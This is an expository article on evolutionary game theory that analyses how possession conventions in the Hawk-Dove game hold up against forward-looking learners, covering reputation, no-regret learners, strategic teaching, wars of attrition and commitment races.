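# Forward-looking learners and possession conventions

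## Possession conventions and the learners that keep them

A possession convention is a rule for settling contests over something only one party can have. The party already holding it fights to keep it, and the party that comes later gives way. Evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviour spreads when its success depends on what others do, explains such a rule without appeal to law or reasoning. Animals that inherit their behaviour can arrive at it, and so can people or computer programs that adjust to whatever has worked so far. People and programs that adjust this way are myopic learners, meaning that they respond to others' current or past behaviour and ignore their own effect on what others will learn.

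A forward-looking learner takes into account how its actions now will affect others' behavior later. An intruder of this kind might fight today because it expects an owner who gets hurt often enough to start yielding, which would make later wins easy. Biologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied players who think ahead like this, though mostly not in disputes over possession. Whether a possession convention survives such players depends on what made it stable to begin with.

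### The Hawk-Dove game

Animals with dangerous weapons often settle disputes without using them. *Biology and Evolutionary Games* (Broom and Křivan, 2016) cites a count of encounters between red deer stags in which only 14 of 50 ended in a fight. One old explanation was that restraint is good for the species. In 1973, the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a model in which restraint follows from individual advantage alone. This model became the Hawk-Dove game.

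Two players contest a prize worth V. Each chooses Hawk (fight) or Dove (yield if the other fights). A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, who gets nothing. Two Doves share it, or each get it half the time. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so the average payoff is (V − C)/2. The worked example from here on, the standard game, sets V = 2 and C = 4. Payoffs go to the player choosing the row:

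| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

The Hawk–Dove game has the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Driving straight corresponds to Hawk and swerving to Dove. The match holds only while the cost of a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2020) points out that if C falls below V, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which fighting is the better choice whatever the other side does. A convention about who should yield would serve no purpose there, so C is assumed to exceed V from here on.

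Suppose first that the players cannot tell themselves apart. If everyone else plays Hawk with probability p, a Hawk in the standard game earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and a Dove earns 1 − p. Hawk does better when p is below 1/2 and Dove does better when p is above it, so the population settles at p = 1/2, or V/C in general. The average payoff there is (V/2)(1 − V/C), which is 0.5 in the standard game. This is half of the 1 that each player would earn in a population of pure Doves, because a quarter of all contests are fights. But a population of pure Doves would not last, since a single Hawk among them would earn 2.

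### Adding an owner and an intruder

In most real contests the two sides can tell themselves apart because one of them was there first. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, asked what would happen if such a difference affected neither the value of the prize nor the odds in a fight, a case they called an uncorrelated asymmetry. A strategy then has to specify what its user does in each role. Maynard Smith, in *Asymmetric games*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, adds that both contestants know their roles for certain and have the same options.

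That gives four pure strategies. Two of them ignore the role: always Hawk and always Dove. The possession convention, "Hawk when owner, Dove when intruder", goes by the name Bourgeois in biology. The reverse rule, "Dove when owner, Hawk when intruder", is Anti-Bourgeois. If each player is owner half the time, the average payoffs in the standard game are these:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois | Against Anti-Bourgeois |
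|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The third column matters most. Two followers of the possession convention never fight. Each gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1, the same as in a population of pure Doves. Against a follower, a pure Hawk gets 2 as owner but loses 1 as intruder because the owner fights back, for an average of 0.5. A pure Dove also averages 0.5, with 1 as owner, since both sides yield and share, and 0 as intruder. Anti-Bourgeois does worst because it fights the follower as intruder and needlessly shares as owner. Every departure from the convention therefore lowers the average payoff by at least half a point. This makes the convention the only best reply to itself, which game theorists call a strict equilibrium.

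Maynard Smith and Parker had a slightly weaker test in mind, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A strategy I is an ESS if, against any rare alternative J, either I earns more against I than J does, or the two earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J earns against itself. A strict equilibrium meets the first condition. The earlier mixture of half Hawk and half Dove is an ESS when there are no roles, but not once they exist. Every strategy, including Bourgeois, earns 0.5 against that mixture, so the second condition decides. The mixture fails it because Bourgeois earns 1 against itself, while the mixture earns only 0.5 against Bourgeois. A few followers of a possession rule can therefore spread through a population that ignores possession.

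Selten proved in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (working paper 1978, journal article 1980) that only strict equilibria, and so only pure choices in each role, can be evolutionarily stable in games of this type. As Broom and Křivan explain, the theorem rests on two assumptions: a player's strategy does not affect how often it lands in each role, and payoffs within a role are linear, as in the table above. The first assumption is a strong one for possession, because an intruder who wins a fight normally becomes the owner, so a more aggressive animal may well spend more of its life as an owner. If either assumption fails, mixtures can be stable.

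*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, in contests where roles do not affect payoffs, the stable outcomes are the strict, symmetric cases of what the game theorist Robert Aumann named correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal suggests an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the suggestion. When possession settles the contest, the signal is who came first. Looking back on the 1976 paper in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) wrote that it was almost as if animals could toss a coin to decide the winner.

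The last column of the table is the third column with the two conditional rules swapped. A population in which intruders fight and owners yield also averages 1 and also penalises every deviation by at least half a point, so nothing in the model favours owners. In nature the possession convention is common and its reverse is rare, so something outside the model must explain the difference. Biologists have proposed several explanations. One is infinite regress, an argument that Broom and Křivan credit to Maynard Smith. Under the reverse rule, a displaced owner immediately becomes an intruder entitled to displace its successor, so the two could keep swapping places forever. In later models, this left the possession convention as the only stable rule in some circumstances, but not in all.

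A second candidate is that ownership is rarely completely irrelevant. Maynard Smith and Parker themselves thought that any real asymmetry would probably affect value or fighting ability. For a related contest of endurance, they showed that if owners have even slightly more to gain, a population that starts out ignoring the difference can evolve towards the rule that favours owners but not towards the opposite rule. Either rule would be stable once in place. Field researchers have worked hard to find such differences in value. Maynard Smith replied that these differences only sometimes exist, and that ownership could settle the contest whether or not they did.

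### Four myopic learning rules

A convention is stable if nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. Explaining how a population reaches a convention also requires an account of how behaviour changes. Sandholm (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, names two sources of change: natural selection through births and deaths, and individuals who apply "myopic decision rules". Four versions of these processes matter for the later comparison with foresight. Let x be the probability that an owner plays Hawk, and y the probability that an intruder does. An owner who plays Hawk rather than Dove gains (V − Cy)/2, which is 1 − 2y in the standard game. An intruder's gain in that game is 1 − 2x. So a player in either role should play Hawk if fewer than half of those in the other role do.

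**Replicator dynamics** is the usual model of natural selection. Each type of behaviour grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Broom and Křivan present a version with separate populations of owners and intruders, where x is the share of owners that fight and y is the share of intruders that fight. In this version, the standard game gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x). There is an unstable equilibrium where half of each population fights. If owners start out slightly more aggressive than intruders, intruders do better by yielding, which makes it safer for owners to fight, and the populations move towards x = 1, y = 0. If intruders start out slightly more aggressive, the opposite convention develops. Something similar holds in a single population whose members take both roles. Hofbauer and Sigmund's (2003) survey, *Evolutionary Game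 Dynamics*, includes the theorem that any population starting close enough to a strict equilibrium converges to it.

**Imitation of the more successful** needs no births or deaths. A player compares its earnings with those of someone picked at random and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Averaged over a large population, this produces the replicator equation again, and Sandholm notes that the equation can be read as describing either process. Imitation settles on a role-based rule for the same reason. Near the convention, followers average 1 and deviants 0.5 or less, so deviants copy followers. But they must copy either the whole rule or the behaviour of others in the same role. An intruder who noticed only that Hawks, all of them owners, were earning 2 that day would copy the fighting without the condition that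 only owners fight.

In fictitious play, the classic form of **best response to past play**, a player tallies how often opponents in each role have fought, assumes they will continue at that rate, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose that intruders fought in four of the last ten contests and owners in six. An owner then expects 0.8 from Hawk and 0.6 from Dove, so it fights. An intruder expects 0.2 from Hawk and 0.4 from Dove, so it yields. The contest adds a fighting owner and a yielding intruder to the tallies, which gives the next pair more reason to do the same, and the convention that owners fight and intruders yield becomes fixed. This requires an initial imbalance. If the tallies start out equal, owner and intruder keep making the same choice as each other, fighting together and then yielding together, and average about 0, which is worse than the role-blind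 mixture.

**Gradient learning** is the rule that most modern machine learning uses in some form. The learner has a probability of fighting in each role. It calculates, or estimates from experience, which direction of small change would raise its payoff, and moves the probability that way. The slope is 1 − 2y for an owner and 1 − 2x for an intruder, as before. If x starts at 0.6 and y at 0.4, and each step is a tenth of the slope, the first step takes the pair to 0.62 and 0.38 and the second to 0.644 and 0.356. After nine steps, the owner always fights and the intruder never does. Each side computes its slope as if the other's probability were fixed, although both change at every step. LOLA, an algorithm designed to steer other learners, instead includes the opponent's next step in the calculation.

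None of the four rules involves understanding ownership. An owner who has learned by one of them fights because intruders have been yielding, and would stop fighting if intruders stopped yielding. This makes the convention self-enforcing against a lone deviant, who loses at least half a point per contest and gives up. It may also let a deviant who is willing to lose for a while manipulate the convention.

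### Three things foresight could do

A player who sees this could respond in roughly three ways. The first is to keep following the convention. A forward-looking intruder may calculate that fighting an owner would lose it a point now (−1 instead of 0), and that either the owner will not change soon enough to make up the loss or other players will get most of the benefit. Possession would then predict who yields as well as it does among myopic players. Fights would stay rare, and each player would average close to 1 over the two roles.

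The second possibility is that a forward-looking player exploits opponents who follow the rule. It fights in both roles and accepts the injuries until its opponent learns to yield even when in possession. After that it collects 2 in every contest and the opponent gets 0. Whether this gain outweighs the earlier losses from fighting depends on how patient the player is and how long the two go on meeting. An observer would see a burst of fighting that dies away, after which the players' identities, rather than their roles, predict who gives way. The pair's average payoff returns to 1 once the fighting stops, just as under the convention, so an experimenter has to record earnings by player and role to detect the exploitation. If the whole population switched to the reverse rule instead, intruders would take every prize, but nobody would stay exploited, because a player who loses as owner wins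 as intruder.

Third, foresight might restore the fighting that the convention prevented. If two players each expect the other to learn to yield, both may keep playing Hawk, each assuming that the other resists only because it hasn't learned yet. Fights would then persist, and both sides would earn well below 1. The role-blind mixture is a baseline for comparison, with fights in a quarter of contests and an average payoff of 0.5. A population earning about that much no longer benefits from the possession cue, and one earning less would do better to ignore roles and randomise. If every contest is a fight, each player loses one point per contest.

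Some fighting can have causes other than foresight. Maynard Smith and Parker found that escalated contests reappear when contestants have imperfect information about the asymmetry, because both animals may think they are the favoured side. Learners that explore at random will also fight occasionally. A fair test therefore compares forward-looking and myopic players in the same game, with the same errors, and runs long enough to distinguish temporary fighting during learning from fighting that persists.

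It also needs a possession cue, which most simulations of learning in Chicken and Hawk-Dove lack. The model of Hall and colleagues is typical. The same two animals meet repeatedly, and neither owns anything. In most conditions a dominance relationship is stable, with one animal regularly fighting and the other regularly yielding. Such a fixed pair can show one player training the other to submit, or both refusing to, but not whether possession would have protected the loser. The animals can respond to what each did in the previous round and to their relative fighting ability, which some know from the start and others learn by fighting, but not to who was there first.

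## Theory of patient players in a fixed pair

Suppose the same intruder meets the same owner repeatedly. The owner is a myopic learner who has settled on fighting. The intruder is patient and knows how the owner learns. If the intruder follows the possession convention, it gets 0 in every contest. If it fights, it loses 1 each time until the owner starts to yield, after which it gains 2 each time. Whether fighting is worthwhile depends on how many times the owner will fight before it yields.

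### The break-even point

Let δ be the discount factor per contest, the weight that the intruder gives to its next contest as intruder relative to the present one. A δ of 0.95 can stand for impatience, or for a 5% chance after each contest that the two never meet again. In a campaign of n fights, the intruder loses 1 + δ + ... + δ^(n−1), which equals (1 − δ^n)/(1 − δ). The prizes that follow are worth 2δ^n/(1 − δ), so the campaign is worthwhile if 2δ^n exceeds 1 − δ^n, which simplifies to δ^n > 1/3. The longest worthwhile campaign is 21 fights at δ = 0.95, 4 at 0.8, and 109 at 0.99. The intruder's discounted average gain per contest is 3δ^n − 1, which approaches 2 as the intruder becomes more patient.

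The sum stays the same if the two players sometimes swap roles, as long as the learner keeps a separate tally for each role. The patient player fights anyway when it is the owner, and the learner keeps yielding to it in those encounters.

Suppose an owner learns by fictitious play and has seen this intruder play Dove m times and never Hawk. In the standard game, the owner fights as long as Hawks make up less than half of its tally. The tally is level after m Hawks, and the owner yields after m + 1. An intruder with δ = 0.95 can therefore profitably overturn a history of 20 peaceful contests, but not one of 21. A long peace protects the convention, and an intruder who means to break it should start at once, because each time it yields it adds another Dove to the owner's tally.

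That protection disappears if the owner forgets. An owner who counts only the last ten contests yields after six fights, no matter how long the peace before them lasted, and the campaign is worthwhile for any δ above about 0.83. An owner who replies only to the previous contest yields after one fight. The gradient learner of the earlier example moves its probability of fighting by a tenth of the slope. Once that probability reaches 1, further peaceful contests don't change it, so ten fights in a row bring it down to 0 regardless of how long the peace lasted.

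In this model, the convention is easier to overturn when fights are more dangerous. Worse injuries do reduce the number of fights an intruder will accept. For general V and C, the campaign is worthwhile if δ^n exceeds (C − V)/(C + V). With C = 10 instead of 4, that fraction rises to 2/3, and an intruder with δ = 0.95 will accept at most 7 fights. But worse injuries also make the owner yield sooner, once Hawks make up more than a fifth of its tally. After 25 peaceful contests, an owner in the standard game would need 26 fights to give way, which is more than the intruder would accept. With C = 10, the owner would need only 7, which is within the intruder's limit.

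All this assumes, generously, that the intruder knows the owner's tally. Suppose instead that it can only guess the chance q that the next fight will be the owner's last. At δ = 0.95, another fight is worthwhile if q is above 2.6%, because the reward is all the future prizes. Fights already lost don't change this threshold. An intruder that guesses q too high could therefore keep fighting a stubborn owner indefinitely, because each new fight would look worthwhile.

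### Reputation

Economists reached a similar result with an opponent who reasons about the patient player instead of keeping a tally. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) considers one long-lived player who meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays only once but can see all earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the pure strategy it would most like to commit to, and its Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn if opponents replied to that commitment as best they could. If opponents assign any positive probability to the player being a type that always uses this strategy, the long-lived player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches one.

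In the standard game, an intruder's Stackelberg strategy is Hawk, which gives a payoff of 2 because the owner's best reply to certain Hawk is Dove. Even a small suspicion that the intruder is a type that always fights is enough to make the owner yield if the intruder keeps fighting. An owner fights only if it thinks the intruder is at most 50% likely to fight, so by Bayes' rule each fight at least doubles its suspicion. If the suspicion starts at one in a thousand, nine doublings bring it above one half, and the owner then has to yield. An intruder that always fights therefore faces at most nine fights, and its payoff per contest is at least 0.89 at δ = 0.95 and at least 1.74 at δ = 0.99.

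The result fails without the suspicion. In the MIT lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea contrasts the result with an earlier theorem by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin for the case where everybody knows the game and the players' payoffs. A patient player can then get a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, including some far below the Stackelberg payoff. One such equilibrium is the possession convention repeated forever. Owners treat each fight as a lapse that the intruder won't repeat, so they keep fighting back, and the intruder has no reason to start fighting.

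A patient intruder therefore overturns the convention when the owner is open to the evidence. A myopic learner always is, because it expects the intruder to keep fighting without considering why it fights. The reputation theorem also requires an opponent with nothing to gain from building its own reputation. This fits an owner who defends once and leaves, but an owner who will face the same intruder for years might fight now to look stubborn.

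### No-regret learners

The 1989 theorem assumes that the owner has the right beliefs. Computer scientists have obtained a similar guarantee for a broad class of learning algorithms without modelling beliefs. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, had the opponent's moves stayed the same. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

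Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a planning player, the "optimizer", can gain against such a learner. They first prove that the optimizer can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg payoff, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. They assume the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always matches or beats. An owner choosing between Hawk and Dove has no such action.

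For possession the proof is almost immediate. The intruder fights every time. Whenever the owner fights back, it earns 1 less than it would have by yielding, so a limit on its regret also limits how often it fights. If an owner starts learning at the first of 10,000 contests and can end with a regret of at most 200, it fights at most 200 times, and the intruder averages at least 1.94 per contest. But Deng and colleagues do not discount the future, so their theorem does not show whether the later gains outweigh those fights for an intruder with a given δ. The owner's gains from fighting earlier Doves also offset its later losses. If it has fought throughout, against m Doves and then a run of Hawks, it has no regret until the Hawks outnumber the Doves.

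Deng and colleagues also found conditions under which the optimizer can get no more than the Stackelberg payoff. One is that the learner has no swap regret, which is a stricter standard than no regret. A learner meets it if, for each action, no other action would have done better over the rounds in which the learner used that one. With only two actions, any no-regret learner meets this standard, so a no-regret owner who can only fight or yield has this protection.

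Limiting the intruder to its Stackelberg payoff protects the owner very little here. In the standard game that payoff is 2, the most anyone can earn in a contest, so the intruder still takes the whole prize. The owner gets 0 and has no regret, because fighting an opponent who always fights would have earned it −1. Low regret measures how well a learner has adapted to its opponent's moves, so an opponent that anticipates how the learner will adapt can leave it with low regret and still win everything.

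The cap can matter in contests with more options. Deng and colleagues built a game in which the learner has three actions and the optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The optimizer can still average 1 per round against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely uses an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. In the first half of the game, the optimizer plays so that one of the learner's actions builds up a very poor record. In the second half, that action would be the learner's best reply and would hurt the optimizer, but the learner avoids it almost to the end because of its record, and the optimizer earns 2 per round in the meantime. An owner with a third option, such as a threat display, might be vulnerable to a similar strategy, although the example does not involve possession.

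In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that finding the best manipulation can be intractable in large games. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can in general plan a near-optimal sequence of actions against a mean-based learner, even when the planner knows both sides' payoffs and the exact learning rule. The shortfall is a fixed amount per round, however long the game. This extended a 2025 result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, which covered one popular algorithm, multiplicative weights. These results do little to protect the possession convention, because the hard games have numbers of actions that grow with the length of play, whereas the intruder's best strategy in Hawk-Dove is to fight every time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also describe work closer to the practical problem of an owner who expects patient intruders,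 in which Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) design the learner's algorithm to earn as much as possible against a range of strategic opponents.

The optimizer's guarantee also depends on there being only one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer earns strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff.

### Why learning an equilibrium invites teaching

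Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, showed that an owner who adopts a cleverer learning rule can still be led, at least for a large class of rules. He looked at uncoupled rules, which respond to the opponent's actions and the learner's own payoffs but ignore the opponent's payoffs. Fictitious play and gradient learning are both uncoupled. Suppose an uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game when both players use it. Schipper proved that a player whose opponent uses that rule does better, over the range of possible games, by using something else.

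The proof compares two games that differ only in one player's payoffs. If she learns honestly in the second game, she reaches an equilibrium where her payoff is 13. If she instead behaves as she would in the first game, her opponent can't tell which game they are playing, because he never looks at her payoffs. He settles on the reply that suits the first game, and she gets 15.

The trick applies to possession with little change. For an intruder that enjoys fighting, Hawk is best whatever the owner does. A rule that finds the equilibrium of every game must lead the owner to yield to this intruder, since yielding is the only sensible reply. An ordinary intruder can then get the same result by acting exactly like the one that enjoys fighting. Schipper calls this strategic teaching, and he showed that it secures at least the Stackelberg payoff in every two-player game that has an equilibrium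 in pure strategies, except games with coincidental ties. The intruder doesn't need to know the owner's payoffs at the start. If the owner's rule uses only a fixed number of recent rounds and ignores the date, the intruder can first experiment to find out how the owner responds and then teach. The results also hold with discounting if the players are patient enough.

Schipper found two kinds of game in which teaching is pointless, and Hawk-Dove is neither kind. In the first, each player can find its equilibrium action just by discarding dominated actions. In the second, a single outcome is best for everybody.

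For the owner, the theorem's weak point is its requirement that the rule ignore the opponent's payoffs. Schipper notes that a player who computes an equilibrium from both sides' payoffs, and then sticks to it whatever the opponent does, cannot be taught. An owner who had settled on "owners fight" in this way would keep fighting whatever the intruder did. But in an important sense it would no longer be a learner, and it would lose 1 per contest for as long as some intruder was prepared to fight it.

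Schipper also concludes that an uncoupled rule that always reaches equilibrium cannot be evolutionarily stable. So the myopic learning that explains how a possession convention arises could be replaced by something more strategic, at least where pairs keep meeting. With random matching, a player who teaches an opponent shares the benefits with everyone who meets that opponent later.

### Imitators are harder to exploit

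Schipper's argument does not apply to imitation, because an imitator looks at what its opponent earns. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a player who copies its opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more with it, and otherwise repeats its own. They matched this imitator against the toughest opponent they could define, one that is infinitely patient, knows the imitator's rule and first move, and cares only about the difference between the two players' total payoffs.

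In Chicken, even this opponent gains almost nothing. If the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can drive straight once and earn more. The imitator then copies it and drives straight forever, because no reply lets the opponent earn more than an imitator who drives straight. In the standard game the opponent's total lead is 2 points, after which either both players drive straight or the opponent swerves. Duersch and colleagues proved that in any symmetric game with two actions, the opponent's total lead over an infinite number of rounds never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. An opponent can exploit an imitator endlessly only in games that contain a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

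A best-responding learner yields to aggression, while an imitator returns it. Imitation is a good defence, but it is "unbeatable" only in relative payoffs, since two players who fight forever are level at −1 per contest. An opponent that cares about its own payoff may foresee this and leave the imitator alone. Against an imitator that starts with Dove, an opponent who plays Hawk gets 2 once and at best 0 afterwards, while one who plays Dove gets 1 every time, so Dove is better for any δ above one half.

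Their model has no owners or intruders, so an imitator with roles needs a rule about what to copy. Three rules are natural candidates in the standard game, and they behave quite differently.

If the imitator copies actions and ignores roles, the convention collapses even without a patient player, because when the imitator is the intruder, it copies the fighting that paid off for the owner.

Suppose instead that the imitator compares its results in each role only with the other player's results in the same role. It then keeps following the convention even if a patient player fights in both roles, so the patient player gains nothing by breaking the convention. The imitator has just lost 1 by fighting as owner, but the only other owner it can observe is its opponent, who also fought and earned 2, so it keeps fighting as owner. It also keeps yielding as intruder, because it saw its opponent do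 worse by fighting in that role.

The third possibility is that the imitator copies whole rules, judging each by one contest in each role. Against a follower of the convention, a player that always fights earns 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, for a total of 1. The follower earns −1 as owner and 0 as intruder. The imitator therefore switches permanently to always fighting, which leaves the patient player 2 points ahead but in a permanent fight. A patient player that cares about its own payoff has no reason to start this fight, because following the convention earns 2 over the same two contests, more than the 1 it gets from fighting even before the imitator retaliates. The convention is therefore quite secure with such a player, but a single aggressor that cares only about being ahead can destroy it.

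### Two patient players

So far only the intruder has looked ahead. If the owner is patient too, it can see that the intruder is fighting to make it yield, and that holding out may make the intruder give up instead. A contest in which each side takes losses while waiting for the other to quit is called a war of attrition.

Suppose each side decides after every fight whether to continue or give up for good. At δ = 0.95, as before, continuing is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 2.6% chance of quitting each time. In the equilibrium in which both sides are willing to fight, each quits at about that rate, which leaves the other indifferent between continuing and giving up. The war then lasts about 19 contests on average, or about 99 at δ = 0.99. More patient players fight longer because a larger future prize justifies waiting for a less likely surrender. Each side's expected payoff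 is 0, so the intruder does no better than if it had respected possession, and the owner loses the entire value of its property in defending it.

But the war has other equilibria. In one, the owner would never quit, so the intruder gives up immediately, which is the possession convention again. In another, the roles are reversed. Even when both players are patient, being first can still decide who wins here if both expect it to.

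Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, removed that freedom to choose between equilibria. They studied two parties dividing a surplus, each of whom might be an "irrational type" that makes a fixed demand and never gives way. A rational party can imitate such a type, and the result looks much like a war of attrition, as Levin (2006) observes in lecture notes on the model, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. When offers can follow each other quickly, there is only one equilibrium, and it involves wasteful delay. The delay disappears as irrational types become very rare, and if there are many possible types on both sides, the parties' payoffs approach shares inversely proportional to their discount rates, so that a party who discounts the future half as fast as the other gets twice as much.

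The same reasoning applies to the standard game with an obstinate type that always fights. As the war goes on, ordinary players drop out at a steady rate, so a player who is still fighting looks more and more likely to be obstinate. In equilibrium, the probability of being obstinate must reach 1 at the same moment for both players. A player who would get there later sometimes surrenders at the very start, so that holding out raises its reputation enough to catch up. Write z for the initial probability that a player is obstinate and λ for its rate of giving up, with subscript 1 for the player that lags and 2 for the other. The player that lags holds out at the start with probability z₁/z₂^(λ₁/λ₂). Each player's λ must keep its opponent willing to fight, so it is proportional to the opponent's discount rate.

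If the players are equally patient, but owners are obstinate 10% of the time and intruders only 1%, the intruder gives up immediately with probability 90%, so something close to the convention survives. If instead both are obstinate 1% of the time and the intruder discounts the future half as fast as the owner, the owner gives up immediately with probability 90%. Possession matters in this model only if it is correlated with obstinacy or patience. An arbitrary cue, which was enough to support a convention among myopic learners, has no effect here. Because Hawk-Dove has no intermediate demands, the more patient side tends to get the whole prize, whereas Abreu and Gul's bargainers would share it.

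How much weight this deserves depends on whether people behave as if they might face obstinate opponents. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran a laboratory version of the bargaining model in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that subjects mimicked the obstinate types.

### Commitment races

Either side can stop fighting in a war of attrition, but a player able to bind itself in advance could skip the war. Kokotajlo (2019) makes a more pessimistic and much less formal argument about such commitments in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a forum post written with self-modifying AI systems in mind. He argues that "consequentialists" want to commit as early as possible and that committing too soon can end in disaster. He uses "consequentialist" to mean an agent that doesn't care about historical facts, such as whether its present options result from somebody's past malicious behaviour.

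In Hawk-Dove, a patient owner yields to an intruder already committed to fighting, because yielding is better from that point on. An intruder that knows this wants to commit first, and so does the owner. Each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, and if both do, they each lose 1 in every contest permanently. The 19-contest average does not apply here, since neither can quit.

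An owner that fights simply because it was there first, whatever the intruder has committed to, is acting on a historical fact and is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. An intruder that knows this gains nothing by committing early. A widely known possession convention might therefore prevent a commitment race by settling in advance whose commitment counts. It would work only if the parties agreed about who came first and the owner was already prepared to fight before the intruder chose.

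The argument may survive the reply that any agent capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable enough to see the trap. The agent has to see it before committing, and less capable predecessors or human designers might already have fixed its policy. A more specific reply, made in the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), is that each side should choose its commitment without first simulating the other, which would remove the advantage of having moved earlier. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. That helps when the parties can divide the prize finely, but not when both commit to Hawk, because those commitments overlap completely.

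An owner could also make early commitment unprofitable by sometimes fighting instead of yielding. If it fights a committed intruder with probability above 2/3, the intruder earns less than 0 and would have done better to respect possession. The owner limits its losses by not fighting every time, but it still loses about 0.67 per contest against any intruder that committed before learning of the policy.

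## Theory of forward-looking players in a large population

In a fixed pair, an intruder that accepts losses to teach an owner to yield also benefits when the owner later yields. Under random matching, the intruder will probably face a different owner next time, and the owner it taught will probably face a different intruder, who gets the benefit instead.

### One manipulator among many

An owner gives way only if it expects more than a fraction V/C of intruders to fight. This threshold is one half in the standard game. Suppose that N players meet at random, take each role half the time and cannot recognise one another. If one player, the manipulator, always fights, it makes up 1/(N − 1) of the intruders that each of the others meets. That is exactly half when N is 3 and less than half when N is 4 or more, so owners with long records keep fighting and the manipulator loses 1 whenever it intrudes.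 If fights are more dangerous, with C = 10, the threshold falls to one fifth, and a lone manipulator can make owners yield, but only in a population of up to five.

Owners with short memories are also harder to manipulate in a large population. In a fixed pair, an owner who counts only the last ten contests yields after six fights. In a population of 100, the chance that at least six of an owner's last ten opponents were the manipulator is about two in ten billion.

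This protection fails if memories are very short. Suppose each player responds only to its previous contest in the same role. When the manipulator intrudes on an owner and fights, that owner yields in its next contest as owner. The intruder in that contest is almost certainly another player, who sees an owner yield and so fights the next time it intrudes. That fight makes another owner yield, so each fight the manipulator starts can set off a chain. The manipulator also ends some chains, because as an owner it fights back against intruders who have begun to fight. In the long run, about half of owners yield and about half of intruders fight, as if nobody could tell who came first. Everyone, including the manipulator, then averages about 0.5, so a single aggressor destroys the convention and halves its own average payoff.

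A player who is always the intruder has more reason to fight. It never ends a chain, so every owner eventually yields and it earns 2 per contest instead of 0. Against 99 such learners, fighting starts to earn more than yielding on average after about 80 contests, and fighting from the start is worthwhile overall if the player's discount factor is above about 0.99.

Ellison's *Learning from Personal Experience* (1997) adds one rational player to a large population of players who learn from their own contests by a form of fictitious play. This learning spreads behaviour by contagion, and the rational player sometimes has an incentive to act non-myopically even though the population is large. In games with two players and two actions each, the contagion favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer one for players unsure what the other side will do. The game's payoffs therefore limit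 where one player's foresight can lead.

The calculation for N players also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A territorial animal with two neighbours meets each of them in half its contests, however large the population. If V/C is even slightly below one half, one aggressive neighbour is enough to make it yield. Whether the change spreads further depends on who meets whom. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) studies myopic players who each interact with a limited set of others, and finds that new behaviour spreads most easily when local interaction is sufficiently uniform and the number of players within k steps does not grow exponentially with k.

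### Recognition and blocs

If owners recognise individuals and keep a separate tally for each, the manipulator is in effect playing in a set of fixed pairs again. It has to run a separate campaign against every owner, with long gaps between meetings. With 20 players and a discount factor of 0.99 per contest, the effective discount factor between meetings with the same owner is about 0.84. By the break-even rule for fixed pairs, a campaign is then worthwhile only if it takes at most 6 fights with each owner, instead of 109. The manipulator does better if owners also watch one another's contests, because its fights with one owner then build its reputation with all of them.

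Players that owners cannot recognise could instead act together. A bloc whose members always fight when they intrude on outsiders can make those outsiders yield if it exceeds a share V/C of the population. But when Hawks exceed that same share, they earn less than Doves. Suppose 60% of the population always fights in the standard game and the other 40% learns to yield both as owners and as intruders. Members of the bloc average 0.2, because most of their contests are fights with each other. Outsiders average 0.4, whereas everyone earned 1 under the convention.

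A bloc can profit if its members recognise one another and keep to the possession convention among themselves. Once outsiders yield, each member of a 60% bloc averages 1 against other members and 2 against outsiders, or 1.4 overall. But outsiders may take a long time to yield. If outside owners learn by fictitious play and remember 20 peaceful contests, each needs about 100 more contests before Hawks make up more than half of the tally when the bloc is 60% of the population, and about 1,000 when it is 51%.

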